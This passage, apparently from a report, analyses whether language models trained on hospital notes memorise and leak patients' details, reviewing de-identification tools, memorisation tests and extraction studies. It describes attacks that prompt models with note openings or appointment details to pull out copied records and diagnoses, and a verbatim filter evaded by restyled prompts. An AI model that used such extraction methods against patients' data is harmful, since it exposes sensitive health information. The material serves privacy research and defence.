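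The rate also depends on the size of the database, so it can't be applied directly to a larger population. If the database were ten times as large, with the same mix of patients, the group of 100 would become 1,000 and the risk would fall to 0.034%. Jiang and colleagues nevertheless apply their rate to the 278 million Americans who live in cities and warn that more than 800,000 people would be exposed. The six facts have only 2 × 6 × 10 × 12 × 2 × 2 = 5,760 possible combinations. Even an attacker who had one register of all 278 million people and predicted every fact perfectly would have to pick at random among everyone with the same combination. On average, the attacker would get one person right per combination, so at most 5,760 in total. An attacker who knew each patient's city could do better, but would need a complete register for every city. The same problem affects Jiang and colleagues'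 estimate of about 170 patients for a dataset the size of MIMIC-IV.

For some patients, however, the experiment probably understates the danger because it reduced each note to six broad categories and ignored the rest. Anna's note mentions a school bus, an arrest and HIV, and a real attacker would use all of them. Jiang and colleagues suggest that an AI agent could check such details against social media and the live web. They didn't test this attack, but it is a more realistic threat to Anna than a random draw from a filtered database.

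### How much the tools miss

The argument so far has assumed that scrubbing works as intended. In practice, a program has to find the identifiers in free text, and researchers measure its recall, the share of real identifiers it finds, and its precision, the share of its removals that were correct.

Three recent studies each compared several de-identification tools. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (Burkin, 2026) tested its author's own open-source toolkit against existing ones, partly on 1,307 intensive-care nursing notes. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues, 2025) used 204 Canadian rheumatology referral letters. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) used 100 notes from a children's cancer service in Houston.

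| Notes | Tool | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing notes (Burkin) | Stanford/Penn model | 96.1% | 63.6% |
| Nursing notes | Burkin's most thorough combination | 98.9% | 54.3% |
| Referral letters (Aghakasiri and colleagues) | Presidio, Microsoft's open-source tool | 76% | 17% |
| Referral letters | Llama 3.3, a general language model | 99% | 75% |
| Cancer notes (Palacios and colleagues) | OpenMed, a purpose-built model | 80.1% | 69.4% |
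| Cancer notes | Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general language model | 96.0% | 88.3% |

The figures aren't comparable between studies, because the notes differ and Aghakasiri and colleagues counted single words while the others counted whole identifiers. But within each study, the general language models did well. Purpose-built tools are more affected by a change of setting. Burkin cites an earlier test in which a model trained on one collection of notes found only 39% of the names in unfamiliar nursing notes, while dictionary-based tools found 97%. The Stanford/Penn model's recall fell to about 74% on Burkin's hospital discharge summaries, though the names in these may have been harder to recognise because Burkin generated them to fill MIMIC's blanks.

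A tool can remove nearly all identifiers and still leave at least one in many notes. In *Morpheus*, Rorris, Stanitsa and colleagues (2026) tested their tool on 500 synthetic Greek discharge notes with about 16 identifiers each. It removed 96.6% of the identifiers, but 42% of the notes still had at least one left, in whole or in part. This is close to what one would expect if the tool found each identifier independently, since the chance of finding all 16 in a note would be 0.966¹⁶, or about 58%. Most of the leftovers were hospital names and addresses. No patient's full name survived, and only three notes kept a complete detail linked to a patient, such as a relative's phone number.

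Researchers disagree about whether a hospital's name counts as an identifier. Rorris and colleagues say Safe Harbor doesn't require its removal. Palacios and colleagues argue that the last item on Safe Harbor's list covers it, because a specialist hospital, a rare diagnosis and a date can together point to one child. The answer changes a tool's score considerably. Of the 211 identifiers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed in Houston, 61 were local terms such as "TCH", for Texas Children's Hospital. With these kinds of terms named in the prompt, the model caught 48 of the 61.

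The people who labelled the notes had missed many of the same terms. Language models removed 414 items that were not in the reference labels, and these at first counted as errors. An expert reviewed 49 of them and judged all 49 to be true identifiers. Palacios and colleagues then relabelled the ten notes with the largest disagreements, which raised the number of identifiers from 1,531 to 1,758. Sonnet's recall on those notes, with the original prompt, dropped from 97.2% to 84.7%. The drop across all 100 notes would be smaller, because these ten were the worst cases. But when a tool misses the same identifiers as the human labellers, its published recall may be too high without anyone noticing.

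Removing more text risks losing clinical information. Presidio's 17% precision on the referral letters means that five of every six words it removed were harmless, and some of them may have been clinically important. In the Greek notes, three-quarters of the clinical details that the tool wrongly altered were drug names or diseases named after doctors, because these look like surnames. Asking a model to check its own work is not a reliable fix either, because when Burkin did so, the model discarded about a quarter of the true identifiers it had found.

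### What pseudonymised training text costs

Replacing names with invented ones protects patients better than blanking them out when a tool misses a name, because a reader can't easily tell that the missed name is real. Researchers call this hiding in plain sight. But if the tool mistakes a drug name for a surname, it replaces the drug with a random person's name, and a model trained on the file could learn errors.

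Vakili and colleagues measured how pseudonymisation affects model performance on Swedish hospital notes. They continued pretraining one version of a BERT model on about 2.8 billion words of original notes, and another on the same notes after automatic pseudonymisation. They then fine-tuned both versions on five tasks, again with original or pseudonymised text, in 300 training runs. The scores below are F1, which combines recall and precision on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column uses the better of their two pseudonymising tools.

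| Task | Original text throughout | Pseudonymised throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Find diagnoses, findings, body parts and drugs | 0.851 | 0.853 |
| Assign groups of diagnosis codes | 0.821 | 0.832 |
| Find diagnoses and rate their certainty | 0.686 | 0.695 |
| Rate the certainty of diagnoses in a whole note | 0.729 | 0.733 |
| Spot harm caused by a drug | 0.186 | 0.205 |

No model trained only on original text did significantly better on any task than one trained only on pseudonymised text. The drug-harm scores are so low that they provide little evidence either way, and the team tested the pseudonymised models on pseudonymised notes, not on the real notes they would process in a hospital. With those limits, the loss of clinical accuracy from pseudonymisation looks close to zero.

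Training a model to find identifiers is the exception. Vakili and colleagues cite an earlier study in which such a model scored 0.862 after training on original notes and 0.728 after training on pseudonymised ones, with both versions tested on real text. A hospital that wants a good tool for removing identifiers therefore still needs some notes that contain real identifiers.

The benefit to privacy is harder to measure. The better of the two Swedish tools found 98% of surnames but only 85% of the names of clinics and other care units, and Vakili and colleagues know of no reliable way to estimate the risk to patients from such figures. They think a model is unlikely to memorise every identifier the tools missed. But a model could also memorise the parts of a note that no tool is meant to remove. If it reproduced the Maria Dunn note word for word, anyone at the depot who knew about the arrest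 would recognise Anna.

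## Memorising a patient and learning medicine

A model that reproduces the Maria Dunn note word for word has plainly retained one patient's record. Most cases are less clear. If a model outputs that Anna Keller has HIV, it may have memorised her file, which means retaining details of a particular training record. It may instead have inferred the infection from her drugs, as a doctor would. This is generalisation, a correct prediction about a person from patterns learned across many people.

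### An exact definition

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave memorisation a definition that researchers can calculate. Train a model on a set of records and note how likely it is to give the right answer for one of them. Then delete that record, train again from scratch and ask the same question:

memorisation = P(right answer, trained with the record) − P(right answer, trained without it)

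These are probabilities over many training runs, because training involves chance and the same data can produce different models. Suppose 90% of the models trained on Anna's file predict HIV when given the rest of her record. If 85% of the models trained without her file also predict it, because her drug list includes an HIV tablet, the score is 0.05 and the prediction reflects ordinary medical knowledge. If only 10% of them predict it, the score is 0.80. Feldman suggests a cut-off such as 0.5 for calling a record memorised.

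Tonekaboni and colleagues illustrate the difference with a 36-year-old patient. A model should suggest tuberculosis if the patient has a cough and weight loss, because those symptoms point to tuberculosis in anyone. If the patient has only high blood pressure and knee pain, the model should not suggest tuberculosis just because the patient's record in the training data mentioned it. Deleting that record would barely affect the first suggestion but would probably remove the second.

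Judging by eye whether a prediction follows from the prompt is less reliable. In one of the team's tests, a model predicted HIV for a patient with a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell, and the researchers accepted this as sound reasoning. The model also predicted alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old who had come to the emergency department with a history of falls. The researchers saw no relevant clue in that prompt, but many emergency doctors would, since drinking is a common cause of falls.

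### One patient with a rare disease

Memorising a patient and learning medicine are nearly the same thing when a disease appears only once in the data. Wilson's disease, an inherited disorder in which copper builds up in the body, affects roughly one person in 30,000, so a hospital with 30,000 patients might have a single case. That patient's record might list a tremor, liver damage and copper-coloured rings around his irises. A model trained only on this hospital's records could not connect the rings to the disease without his record, so his memorisation score would be close to 1. But the same connection could help the next patient who has the rings.

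Feldman argues that a learning algorithm has to memorise some examples to predict as accurately as possible. Large datasets contain many small groups, some of which have only one example. If such a group will turn up again about as often as it did in the training data, memorising its example improves later predictions. If the example is a very rare outlier, memorising it is useless. The algorithm can't distinguish these cases from a single example, so it has to memorise both kinds or lose the useful ones. In Feldman's numerical illustration, with 50,000 examples, about 17% appear only once. An algorithm that failed to fit them would have an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than the best possible algorithm, which would be wrong about 15% of the time.

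*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the argument, suggesting that memorising rare examples also helps a model with new cases that combine their features. However, the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that it is unclear how far such theory applies to more typical datasets. The theory is also about labels, such as a diagnosis, so it gives no reason for a model to retain the arrest of Anna's son. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) use the term "unintended memorisation" for a network's retention of details that are irrelevant to its task and cannot improve its accuracy.

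In the Wilson's disease case, that makes the link between the rings and the disease medical knowledge, even though the model learned it from one man, but the link from his age and rare diagnosis to his treatment for alcoholism is a leak. Tonekaboni and colleagues test for such leaks by prompting a model with a patient's age and a code that occurs only once in the data, then checking for sensitive diagnoses. Two codes raised concern, one for dependence on sedatives and one for a mild manic episode, but each code alone nearly reveals the sensitive category.

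### Why networks memorise

Training adjusts a model to make the training text more probable, which it can do either by memorising a sentence or by understanding it. Carlini and colleagues added one sentence containing a social security number to 5 megabytes of financial news and trained a small network on the text. They stopped training when the network's error on unseen text was lowest. Given the words before the number and its first few digits, the network still completed the rest.

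Memorisation can start before a model has been trained for too long. Li and colleagues saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned a model on Yale patients' records. Verbatim copying had risen substantially by the third or fourth pass through the data, while the model's error on other patients kept falling until the seventh. A developer who stops training when the model is most accurate will therefore still have a model that has memorised some of its training data.

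Rare records increase the risk of memorisation because, as Feldman explains, nothing else in the data predicts them. Repetition also increases the risk. When Carlini and colleagues inserted an invented number into the training data of a translation model, one insertion made the number about 1,000 times more likely than chance, and four were enough for the model to memorise it completely.

How often a model must see a text to memorise it depends on the amount of other data. *Position* (2025) argues that privacy research concentrates too much on memorisation and that exact recall of pretraining text is overrated as a threat, especially for text that appeared fewer than four times. Developers usually pretrain on vast and varied text and pass over it only a few times. This is more reassuring for a sentence that appears once on the web than for hospital models, because medical text is much more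 uniform and fine-tuning often involves several passes over a small set of records.

### Why copied notes make it worse

Doctors' notes repeat a lot of text. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, analysed 104 million notes on nearly 2 million patients of the University of Pennsylvania's health system. They counted a word as duplicated if it fell within a run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's notes. By that measure, 50.1% of the text was duplicated. The share rose from 33.0% in notes from 2015 to 54.2% in notes from 2020.

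Clinicians copy old text because record software requires a new document for every visit, and an important fact from an earlier note stays visible only if they copy it into the latest one. Nearly half of the duplicated text came from a different author's note, so Anna's psychiatrist could repeat Dr Osei's line about the arrest.

More recent figures from intensive care are similar. In *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026) found that trainee doctors at a hospital in Portland, Oregon, copied half the text of their daily notes, and that templates filled in another third. The copied share grew from 42% in 2017 to 56% in 2022. In a sample of 173 notes, 86% had at least one error in the copied text. A model trained on such notes could memorise something false about a patient, and anyone who extracted it would have no reason to doubt it.

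Clinicians usually edit what they copy, but light editing does little to prevent memorisation. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, planted 100-token passages in the training data of four small language models, along with altered copies. A copy with 10 tokens replaced strengthened the models' memory of the original about 0.6 times as much as an exact copy. With half the tokens replaced, the effect was still 0.13 to 0.19 times as large. If Dr Osei's paragraph about Anna's home life appears in four later notes with a few words changed each time, those notes together strengthen a model's memory of it about as much as two and a half exact copies would.

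Developers often remove exact repeats from training data to reduce memorisation, but this leaves edited copies in place. In tests by Shilov and colleagues, shared wording increased memorisation much more than shared meaning did, so a doctor who describes the arrest afresh at each visit should reinforce the model's memory of it less than one who pastes and edits an earlier note. The tests used synthetic passages, not patients' notes, so the exact ratios may differ for clinical text.

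### Comparing patients inside and outside the training data

Feldman's definition requires training a new model for each patient tested. Training Lang1 once would cost about $180,000, so nobody will do this for a whole hospital, and researchers use cheaper substitutes.

One way to test for memorisation is to compare patients in the training data with similar patients whom the developers kept out of it. Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, gave a model the start of each patient's coded record and asked it to continue. Its continuations became more accurate as it received more of the record, both for 3,000 patients in the training data and for 3,000 outside it. Accuracy alone is therefore not evidence of memorisation. Only the gap between the groups is, and it was small here.

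The team also checked whether the model would reveal depression. For each patient, they used the shortest opening that nobody else in the training data shared, so that the prompt identified the patient but contained few medical clues. For comparison, they tested patients with no depression diagnosis, using openings of the same length. The model produced the diagnosis in 11% to 12% of continuations for these patients, roughly the rate of depression in the data. A tester who counted only correct hits would have mistaken some lucky guesses for leaks.

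This method measures a group average, which can hide the memorisation of a few patients. If a model had completely memorised three of the 3,000 training patients, the average would move by at most 0.1 percentage points, and the tester would probably miss it.

### Changing a detail

A tester can also take a prompt that produced a sensitive diagnosis, change a detail that identifies the patient, such as age or a rare code, and run it again. This requires access to the model but no retraining. Suppose a model predicts hepatitis C for a woman of 52 but not for women of 51 or 53 with otherwise identical records. The risk of hepatitis C doesn't change that sharply with age, so the model has probably memorised her record.

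Changes in a prediction with age are hard to interpret because age is also medical information. When Tonekaboni and colleagues varied the age in one prompt, the predicted likelihood of alcohol abuse fell for older people, which could mean the model had simply learned who tends to receive that diagnosis. They treat a large shift after a small change as a warning of memorisation, but a gradual decline over several decades of age is much weaker evidence.

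The prompt may also contain the answer. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, measure this overlap as the longest run of characters that the answer shares with the prompt, divided by the length of the answer. If a prompt includes the fax number 555-0142 and the model then produces the phone number 555-0143, the prompt already contained the first six of the seven digits, and the score is 0.86. Across 32 languages, the models they tested recovered email addresses and phone numbers almost only when this overlap was high. They conclude that earlier studies overstated leakage.

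The models were trained on public web pages, where a person's phone number may appear only once, so the result is weak evidence about clinical notes that repeat a patient's details over years. But the precaution matters in medicine too, because a prompt that mentions metformin strongly suggests that the patient has diabetes, even though the two words share few letters.

### Planting a canary

The cleanest test of memorisation uses a fact that medical knowledge could not predict. Carlini and colleagues insert a random sequence, called a canary, into the training data and train the model as usual. They then compare the probability the model gives the canary with those it gives other random sequences they could have inserted but didn't. Suppose the tester adds "locker number 482913" to Anna's note. There are a million possible six-digit numbers, and someone who hasn't seen the note has no reason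 to prefer any of them.

The probability of the true canary on its own would mislead. A decent model finds "Mary had a little lamb" more likely than "correct horse battery staple" even if it trained only on the second phrase. The tester therefore sorts all the candidates from most to least likely and finds the true canary's rank. Exposure turns the rank into a score:

exposure = log₂(number of possible canaries) − log₂(rank of the true canary)

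For a million candidates, log₂ of the total is 19.93:

| Rank of the true canary | Calculation | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.93 − 0 | 19.9 bits |
| 1,000 | 19.93 − 9.97 | 10.0 bits |
| 500,000 | 19.93 − 18.93 | 1 bit |
| 1,000,000 | 19.93 − 19.93 | 0 bits |

Each extra bit halves the number of guesses needed to reach the canary. A canary the model had never seen would typically rank near the middle of the list, at about 500,000. That rank gives 1 bit, so 1 bit is no evidence of memorisation.

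*Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), which uses the same formula, points out that an exposure score has meaning only alongside the number of candidates. With two candidates, the maximum is 1 bit. The study also notes that ranking the true code against alternatives can reveal slight memorisation even when the model never outputs the code. A high exposure does not mean that an ordinary user would see the canary. Carlini and colleagues inserted a nine-digit number that ranked first among a billion candidates, but the number began with 2 and the model's most likely first digit was 0.

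Stibbe and colleagues adapted the method to patients' records by adding a random marker, A or B, to the end of each one. Nothing in a patient's history predicts the marker, so a model that favours the correct marker for training patients must have retained something about them individually. To check that the test could detect memorisation, they overtrained a model on only 1,000 patients, and it recovered nearly every marker. For patients outside the training data, it did no better than chance.

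Someone has to plant canaries before training, so outsiders cannot use them to check a model that a company has already built. A model may also retain a random marker without retaining a diagnosis, or the reverse.

### The same secret in other words

Researchers usually count text as verbatim memorisation if it exactly matches at least 30 consecutive tokens of the training data. This threshold excludes most coincidences, but a model can leak Anna's diagnosis in far fewer tokens. Her note reads "HIV stable, takes her tablet daily". A model might write "she has a well-controlled retroviral infection and is on lifelong treatment", which reveals the same thing in almost entirely different words.

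In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022), Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues built a filter that blocked every exact reproduction of training text, then got around it by slightly changing prompts to ask for a different style. Li and colleagues found up to twice as many possible cases of memorisation when they also counted near-matches and passages with the same meaning.

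Exact matching can also count text that reveals nothing about a patient. Li and colleagues read 800 outputs in which a medical model had reproduced at least 50 consecutive tokens of its training text. In 192 of them, the text was the same disclaimer that the WikiDoc website is an educational tool. Another 118 contained drug information, which a medical model ought to retain. Li and colleagues therefore distinguish beneficial memorisation, such as recalling a guideline, from uninformative repetition of boilerplate and harmful reproduction of patients' details. The phrase "Lungs clear, heart regular" would be boilerplate even if it came from Anna's note.

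Looser matching again makes it hard to tell memorisation from medical knowledge. If a model is given "takes metformin" and produces "has type 2 diabetes", its output matches the meaning of Anna's record, but it would have done so even without her file in the training data. Comparison with patients outside the data is therefore even more important for matches in meaning than for word-for-word matches.

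## How often language models reproduce patients' notes

Published rates range from almost zero to copied text in 96% of a model's outputs. Much of the difference comes from how the developers trained the model and how much the person prompting it already knew about the patient.

### An early test that found little

In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) trained BERT on notes from MIMIC-III, an earlier edition of the Boston dataset. Because MIMIC contains no patients' names, they inserted names from US government lists into the notes. They then gave the model sentences such as "Mr John Doe is a patient with ..." and measured how well each possible diagnosis fitted the blank.

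Across 27,906 patients, the model's ranking of diagnoses had an average AUROC of 0.61. Ranking diagnoses by how common they were in the dataset, without using the patient's name, scored 0.93, so an attacker would have done better by assuming that every patient had the usual intensive-care diagnoses. The researchers then added the patient's name to every sentence of the notes to make the attack easier, but the AUROC rose only to 0.62.

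The team also trained a second, smaller model to predict from BERT's internal representation of a name and a diagnosis whether the two belonged together. It scored 0.917 with the name and 0.932 without it, so it had learned which diagnoses are common but nothing useful about the patient.

These results don't carry over to current models, for reasons the team foresaw. BERT learns to fill in hidden words from the words on both sides, and it writes text poorly. GPT-2 and its successors are built to continue text, so anyone can give them the opening of a note to complete. BERT is also much smaller, with about 110 million parameters in its standard version, while most models in the later tests have billions. When Lehman and colleagues had their BERT write 500,000 passages, 23.5% of the sentences that named a patient also contained one of that patient's conditions, compared with 12.2% for an ordinary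 BERT that had never seen the notes. The team couldn't tell whether the difference came from memorising individual patients or from learning which conditions are common in intensive care. It advised researchers to release only models trained on fully de-identified notes.

### Continuing a record from its opening

In a study published in *Nature Communications* in June 2026, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to name diagnoses from the 10,000 Yale inpatient records, without removing the identifiers. They then gave the model the opening of a training record and checked whether its continuation reproduced at least 30 consecutive tokens from the rest of the record.

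| Length of the opening | Matches before fine-tuning | Matches after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.00% | 2.29% |
| 100 tokens | 0.08% | 3.89% |
| 200 tokens | 0.69% | 17.26% |
| 300 tokens | 4.17% | 23.82% |
| 500 tokens | 7.24% | 28.17% |

Before fine-tuning (middle column), the model had almost certainly never seen these private records, yet it still matched 7.24% of the time when given a 500-token opening. Hospital records contain a lot of standard wording, and a long opening often includes phrases that appear again later in the same record. Fine-tuning therefore accounts for about 21 percentage points of the 28.17%. A second model, Med-Llama-3, which had already been further pretrained on medical text, gave slightly higher figures, from 4.63% with the shortest opening to 30.52% with the longest.

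The high rates also apply only when the attacker already has a lot of the record. A 500-token opening is more than three times as long as Anna Keller's entire note. Fifty tokens would cover roughly its first two lines, up to the words "diabetes follow-up", and for an attacker who knows that much the rate is about one in 44.

Developers have a good reason to accept some of this risk. Fine-tuning increased how often the model's first suggested diagnosis was correct, from 48.6% to 54.8% of patients, with larger gains in heart and kidney medicine.

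Continued pretraining produced more word-for-word copying than fine-tuning did. Me-LLaMA's developers included MIMIC-III notes in its training text. Given a 50-token opening from those notes, it continued the text word for word 15.32% of the time, against 0.10% for the general model Llama 2. Li and colleagues conclude that memorisation is much more common in medical models than in general ones, for which earlier work had found rates of about 0.1%. That holds only for some medical text. Meditron, another medical model, copied clinical guidelines 10.48% of the time but research articles only 0.25% of the time, against 0.18% for Llama 2. Its developers had trained it on 46,000 guidelines and 4.9 million articles. A hospital's notes are more like the guidelines, since they are fewer than the articles and repeat one another. The rate for guidelines rose to 21.78% in a version of Meditron with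 ten times as many parameters.

### What the copied text contained

A 30-token match could be a harmless phrase, so Li and colleagues also looked for identifiers. They ran a detection program over 10,000 outputs of the fine-tuned Llama 3 and checked each hit by hand against the patient's original notes. They confirmed 3,192 identifiers: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations.

That is about one for every three outputs, but it does not mean that the model exposed a third of the patients, because one output can contain several identifiers and some of the names are clinicians'. The paper's invented example of a leaked name is a doctor's signature on a scan report. The count also comes from the fine-tuned model alone, so it may include ages that the model repeated from the prompt or got right by chance. The 901 names are harder to explain this way, because a model can seldom guess a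 name that isn't in the prompt.

The team then read in full 200 outputs chosen at random from those that scored above 0.2 on ROUGE-L, its threshold for noticeable overlap with the original record. ROUGE-L runs from 0 to 1 and is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, even with other words in between. The 200 outputs contained 128 pieces of potentially sensitive information. The rate among all outputs must be lower, because the team sampled only outputs that already resembled the record.

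The detection program had missed 30 of the 128. The paper takes this as a sign that automatic de-identification would let identifiers through, but 23 of the 30 were the patient's gender, which HIPAA's Safe Harbor list lets a hospital keep. The other 98 pieces fell outside the usual definition of an identifier altogether:

| Type of information | Number |
|---|---|
| Laboratory findings and medications | 36 |
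| Relatives, mostly who had described the patient's history | 34 |
| Use or abuse of alcohol, drugs or tobacco | 19 |
| Names and locations of hospitals, and one doctor's name | 9 |

Most patients would probably not mind a stranger reading that "the daughter provided medical history", the paper's example of a mention of relatives. The 19 mentions of substance use are more sensitive, and a program that removes names and dates would leave all of them in the training text.

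### Whether further training removes it

Fine-tuning a model for a new task may not overwrite what it memorised earlier. Li and colleagues compared the 50-token passages that Meditron reproduced from its pretraining text before and after fine-tuning on medical exam questions. When they prompted it with 500-token openings from the guidelines, 87% of the passages that at least one version reproduced were reproduced by both.

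The paper reports that up to 87% of memorised content survived fine-tuning. This slightly understates persistence, because the total includes passages that only the fine-tuned version reproduced. The fine-tuned version still reproduced about 93% of the passages that the original had reproduced. That share was between 59% and 83% with shorter openings, or with research abstracts instead of guidelines.

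These figures may not apply to a line that appears only in Anna's notes, because guidelines are public and many organisations publish similar advice. Still, they make it unsafe to assume that further training on other data has removed patients' details from a model.

### A German test with few exact names

Fine-tuning a model on patients' records doesn't always make it reproduce the names in them. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven small and medium-sized models to write patients' follow-up plans, using 26,306 discharge summaries from the orthopaedics department of a Munich hospital. They then gave each model the exact text that came just before a person's name in a summary and checked whether the model produced the name.

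The summaries contained roughly 30,000 names, and the models produced very few of them. Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) produced the right name 13 times before fine-tuning and eight times after. The largest model, Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters), went from 51 to 40. The biggest increase among the seven models was from 12 to 19. The models could evidently guess a few names from context without having seen the summaries, and fine-tuning helped very little.

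The training task probably explains part of the contrast with Yale. In Munich, names appeared only in the text the model read, not in the plans it learned to write. But the Yale models also learned to write a diagnosis rather than the record, so the task can't be the whole explanation. The two teams counted different things as well. A run of 30 matching tokens may be entirely ordinary medical phrasing, while a name must match exactly.

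Szep and colleagues also found that how often a name appeared in the summaries explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often a model produced it. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, but the models produced them only when the team made the training steps about ten times larger. A name's position in the document and its usefulness for the task therefore seem to matter as well as repetition.

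### Starting from an appointment reminder

The Yale and Munich tests both gave the model part of a real record. Most people who might want to know Anna's diagnoses, such as her employer or a relative, don't have any part of her record. Ronaghi and colleagues therefore ranked attackers by what they could plausibly know and tested each level separately.

They continued pretraining Qwen3.5-9B, an open 9-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on their 378,035 identifiable notes from small family practices. The notes covered 26,948 patients in 44 US states from 2019 to 2025, an average of 14 notes per patient. The team looked for six sensitive diagnoses: depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder, bipolar disorder, HIV and abortion. For each diagnosis, they selected 200 patients from the training data and a comparison group of 200 similar patients from outside it. They used GPT-5 to judge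 whether each output attributed the diagnosis to the patient.

| What the attacker knows | Average AUROC for the six diagnoses | Advantage over patients outside the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, marital status, occupation, number of children | 0.528 | 0.000 |
| The same, plus name | 0.568 | +0.020 |
| The same, plus name and some medications | 0.593 | +0.024 |
| Name, date of birth, date of last visit, doctor, practice location | 0.739 | +0.223 |

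An attacker with only public facts about Anna would learn nothing from this model. Knowing her name and some of her prescriptions would help a little, but it would help about as much with a patient the model had never seen, so that gain is ordinary inference. Appointment details, which contain no medical information, raise the AUROC far more for patients in the training data than for others. The gap was largest for HIV (+0.32) and abortion (+0.29). For patients outside the training data, the AUROC for HIV was therefore about 0.50, which is chance.

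The amount of copied text rose in the same way. With public facts, an average of 4.8% of each output consisted of runs of at least 30 tokens from the patient's own notes. With the appointment details, 95.9% of outputs contained at least one such run, and those outputs drew on an average of 2.81 different notes. Of the copied passages, 28.7% joined text from several notes, so someone who knows about one visit can get text from visits years earlier.

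The design leaves some doubt about why the appointment details worked so well. Notes in the training data open with the visit date, the doctor and the location, so a prompt with these details looked just like the start of a real note, and the model continued it. The prompts with public facts ended with the words "patient note:", which is not how these notes begin. Part of the increase may come from the format of the prompt rather than the attacker's extra knowledge. An attacker who had Anna's reminder but didn't know the clinic's note template might extract less from the model.

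Knowing even more did not help the attacker find diagnoses. When the prompt also included the reason for the visit and the doctor's account of the illness, 85.6% of the average output was copied text, but the average AUROC for the diagnoses fell to about 0.71. With prompts this detailed, the researchers excluded patients whose prompt already mentioned the diagnosis, so the remaining patients were probably harder cases.

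The risk also differed greatly between diagnoses. With the appointment details, the AUROC was 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV but only 0.58 for depression, which is too close to chance to count as a leak. Depression came up in about three-quarters of all outputs, partly because doctors' standard symptom checklists include it ("negative for anxiety, crying spells, depression"), so its appearance reveals little about any one patient. On these figures, Anna's HIV would be much more exposed than her depression.

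### How much of the copied text was boilerplate

When the model had the appointment details, 36% of the tokens it copied were templates, such as section headings and lists of symptoms that the patient did not have. The share was about 87.5% in the part of the note where doctors list symptoms by body system. The sections on the present illness and past diagnoses consisted mostly of information about the patient.

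Ronaghi and colleagues also searched the whole training set for each copied passage. They found 45% in the notes of more than one patient, and 4.9% in the notes of more than 8,000 patients. A figure such as "95.9% of outputs contained copied text" therefore overstates the harm, since many of the copied words would have been the same for any patient.

More than a third (37.5%) of the passages that were both revealing and specific to one patient appeared in several of that patient's notes. This fits the evidence that text copied from visit to visit is easier to memorise. The line about Anna's son would be a typical case.

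### What a positive result is worth

When the model had the appointment details, its outputs attributing an abortion to the patient were right 98% of the time, and those attributing HIV were right every time. These are the study's most alarming figures, and they need two corrections.

The scores count only outputs that confirm or deny the diagnosis, so they leave out patients whose diagnosis the model didn't mention. For HIV, only 62 of the 200 outputs counted. The published figures imply that the model revealed the infections of about 31 of the 91 patients with HIV, so an attacker would have failed with the other two-thirds. They also imply that it revealed the abortions of about 58 of the 101 patients who had had one.

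The other correction is for how common the diagnosis is. In the test group for abortion, 50.5% of patients had the diagnosis. Among all the patients in the training data, 7.79% did. To carry a positive predictive value (PPV) from one group to the other, first work out how many times more often the model flags a patient who has the diagnosis than a patient who doesn't. Call this number L:

PPV / (1 − PPV) = L × prevalence / (1 − prevalence)

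For abortion, the left side is 0.98 / 0.02 = 49 and the prevalence term is 0.505 / 0.495 = 1.02, so L is about 48. In the full training data, the prevalence term is 0.0779 / 0.9221 = 0.084. Multiplying this by 48 gives about 4.06, so the PPV is 4.06 / 5.06, or 0.80.

The same calculation can't be done for HIV when the attacker knows the appointment details, because the model had no false positives in the sample and its calculated PPV would stay at 1.00 at any prevalence. When the attacker also knew the reason for the visit, the PPV was 0.97.

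| Diagnosis | Prevalence in the test group | PPV in the test group | Prevalence in the training data | PPV at that prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 50.5% | 0.98 | 7.79% | 0.80 |
| HIV | 45.5% | 0.97 | 0.99% | 0.28 |

Someone who ran every patient through the model to find those with HIV would therefore be wrong about seven times in ten. They would be wrong more often in an ordinary practice, because the team trained the model only on patients with at least one of the six diagnoses.

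The 0.28 is a rough estimate because, judging from the published figures, it rests on a single wrong flag among 33. The paper's 95% confidence interval for the 0.97 runs from 0.84 to 1.00. At a prevalence of 0.99%, that means the 0.28 could be anywhere from about 6% to nearly 100%. Narrowing this range would take a test with thousands of patients who don't have HIV.

A low PPV across a population is also little comfort to Anna, because her employer is checking one person rather than screening thousands. If a rumour had already led him to think she had a one-in-five chance of having HIV, the same positive output would raise his estimate to about 90%. The output might also mention the school bus or her son's arrest, which would convince him that the model was describing the right person.

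### How far the results carry

Ronaghi and colleagues say their findings show that such leaks can happen but do not measure how common they are across models. Several of their choices probably pushed the rates up. They left the names in, while most developers would try to remove them. They also trained on the notes for three passes and tested the final version. The model's error on other patients' notes was lowest after the first pass, at 0.409, then rose to 0.420 and 0.447, while its error on the training notes fell from 0.192 to 0.112. A developer who picked the most accurate version would have stopped after one pass, and that version would probably have memorised less.

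The scoring also had errors. A human checker agreed with GPT-5 on 85% of 300 outputs but rejected 19 of the 51 that GPT-5 had marked as revealing a diagnosis, mostly because GPT-5 had inferred the diagnosis from symptoms alone. The team then reviewed all 1,084 positive verdicts of that kind and reversed 890. The published scores use the corrected verdicts, but the checker was one of the paper's authors.

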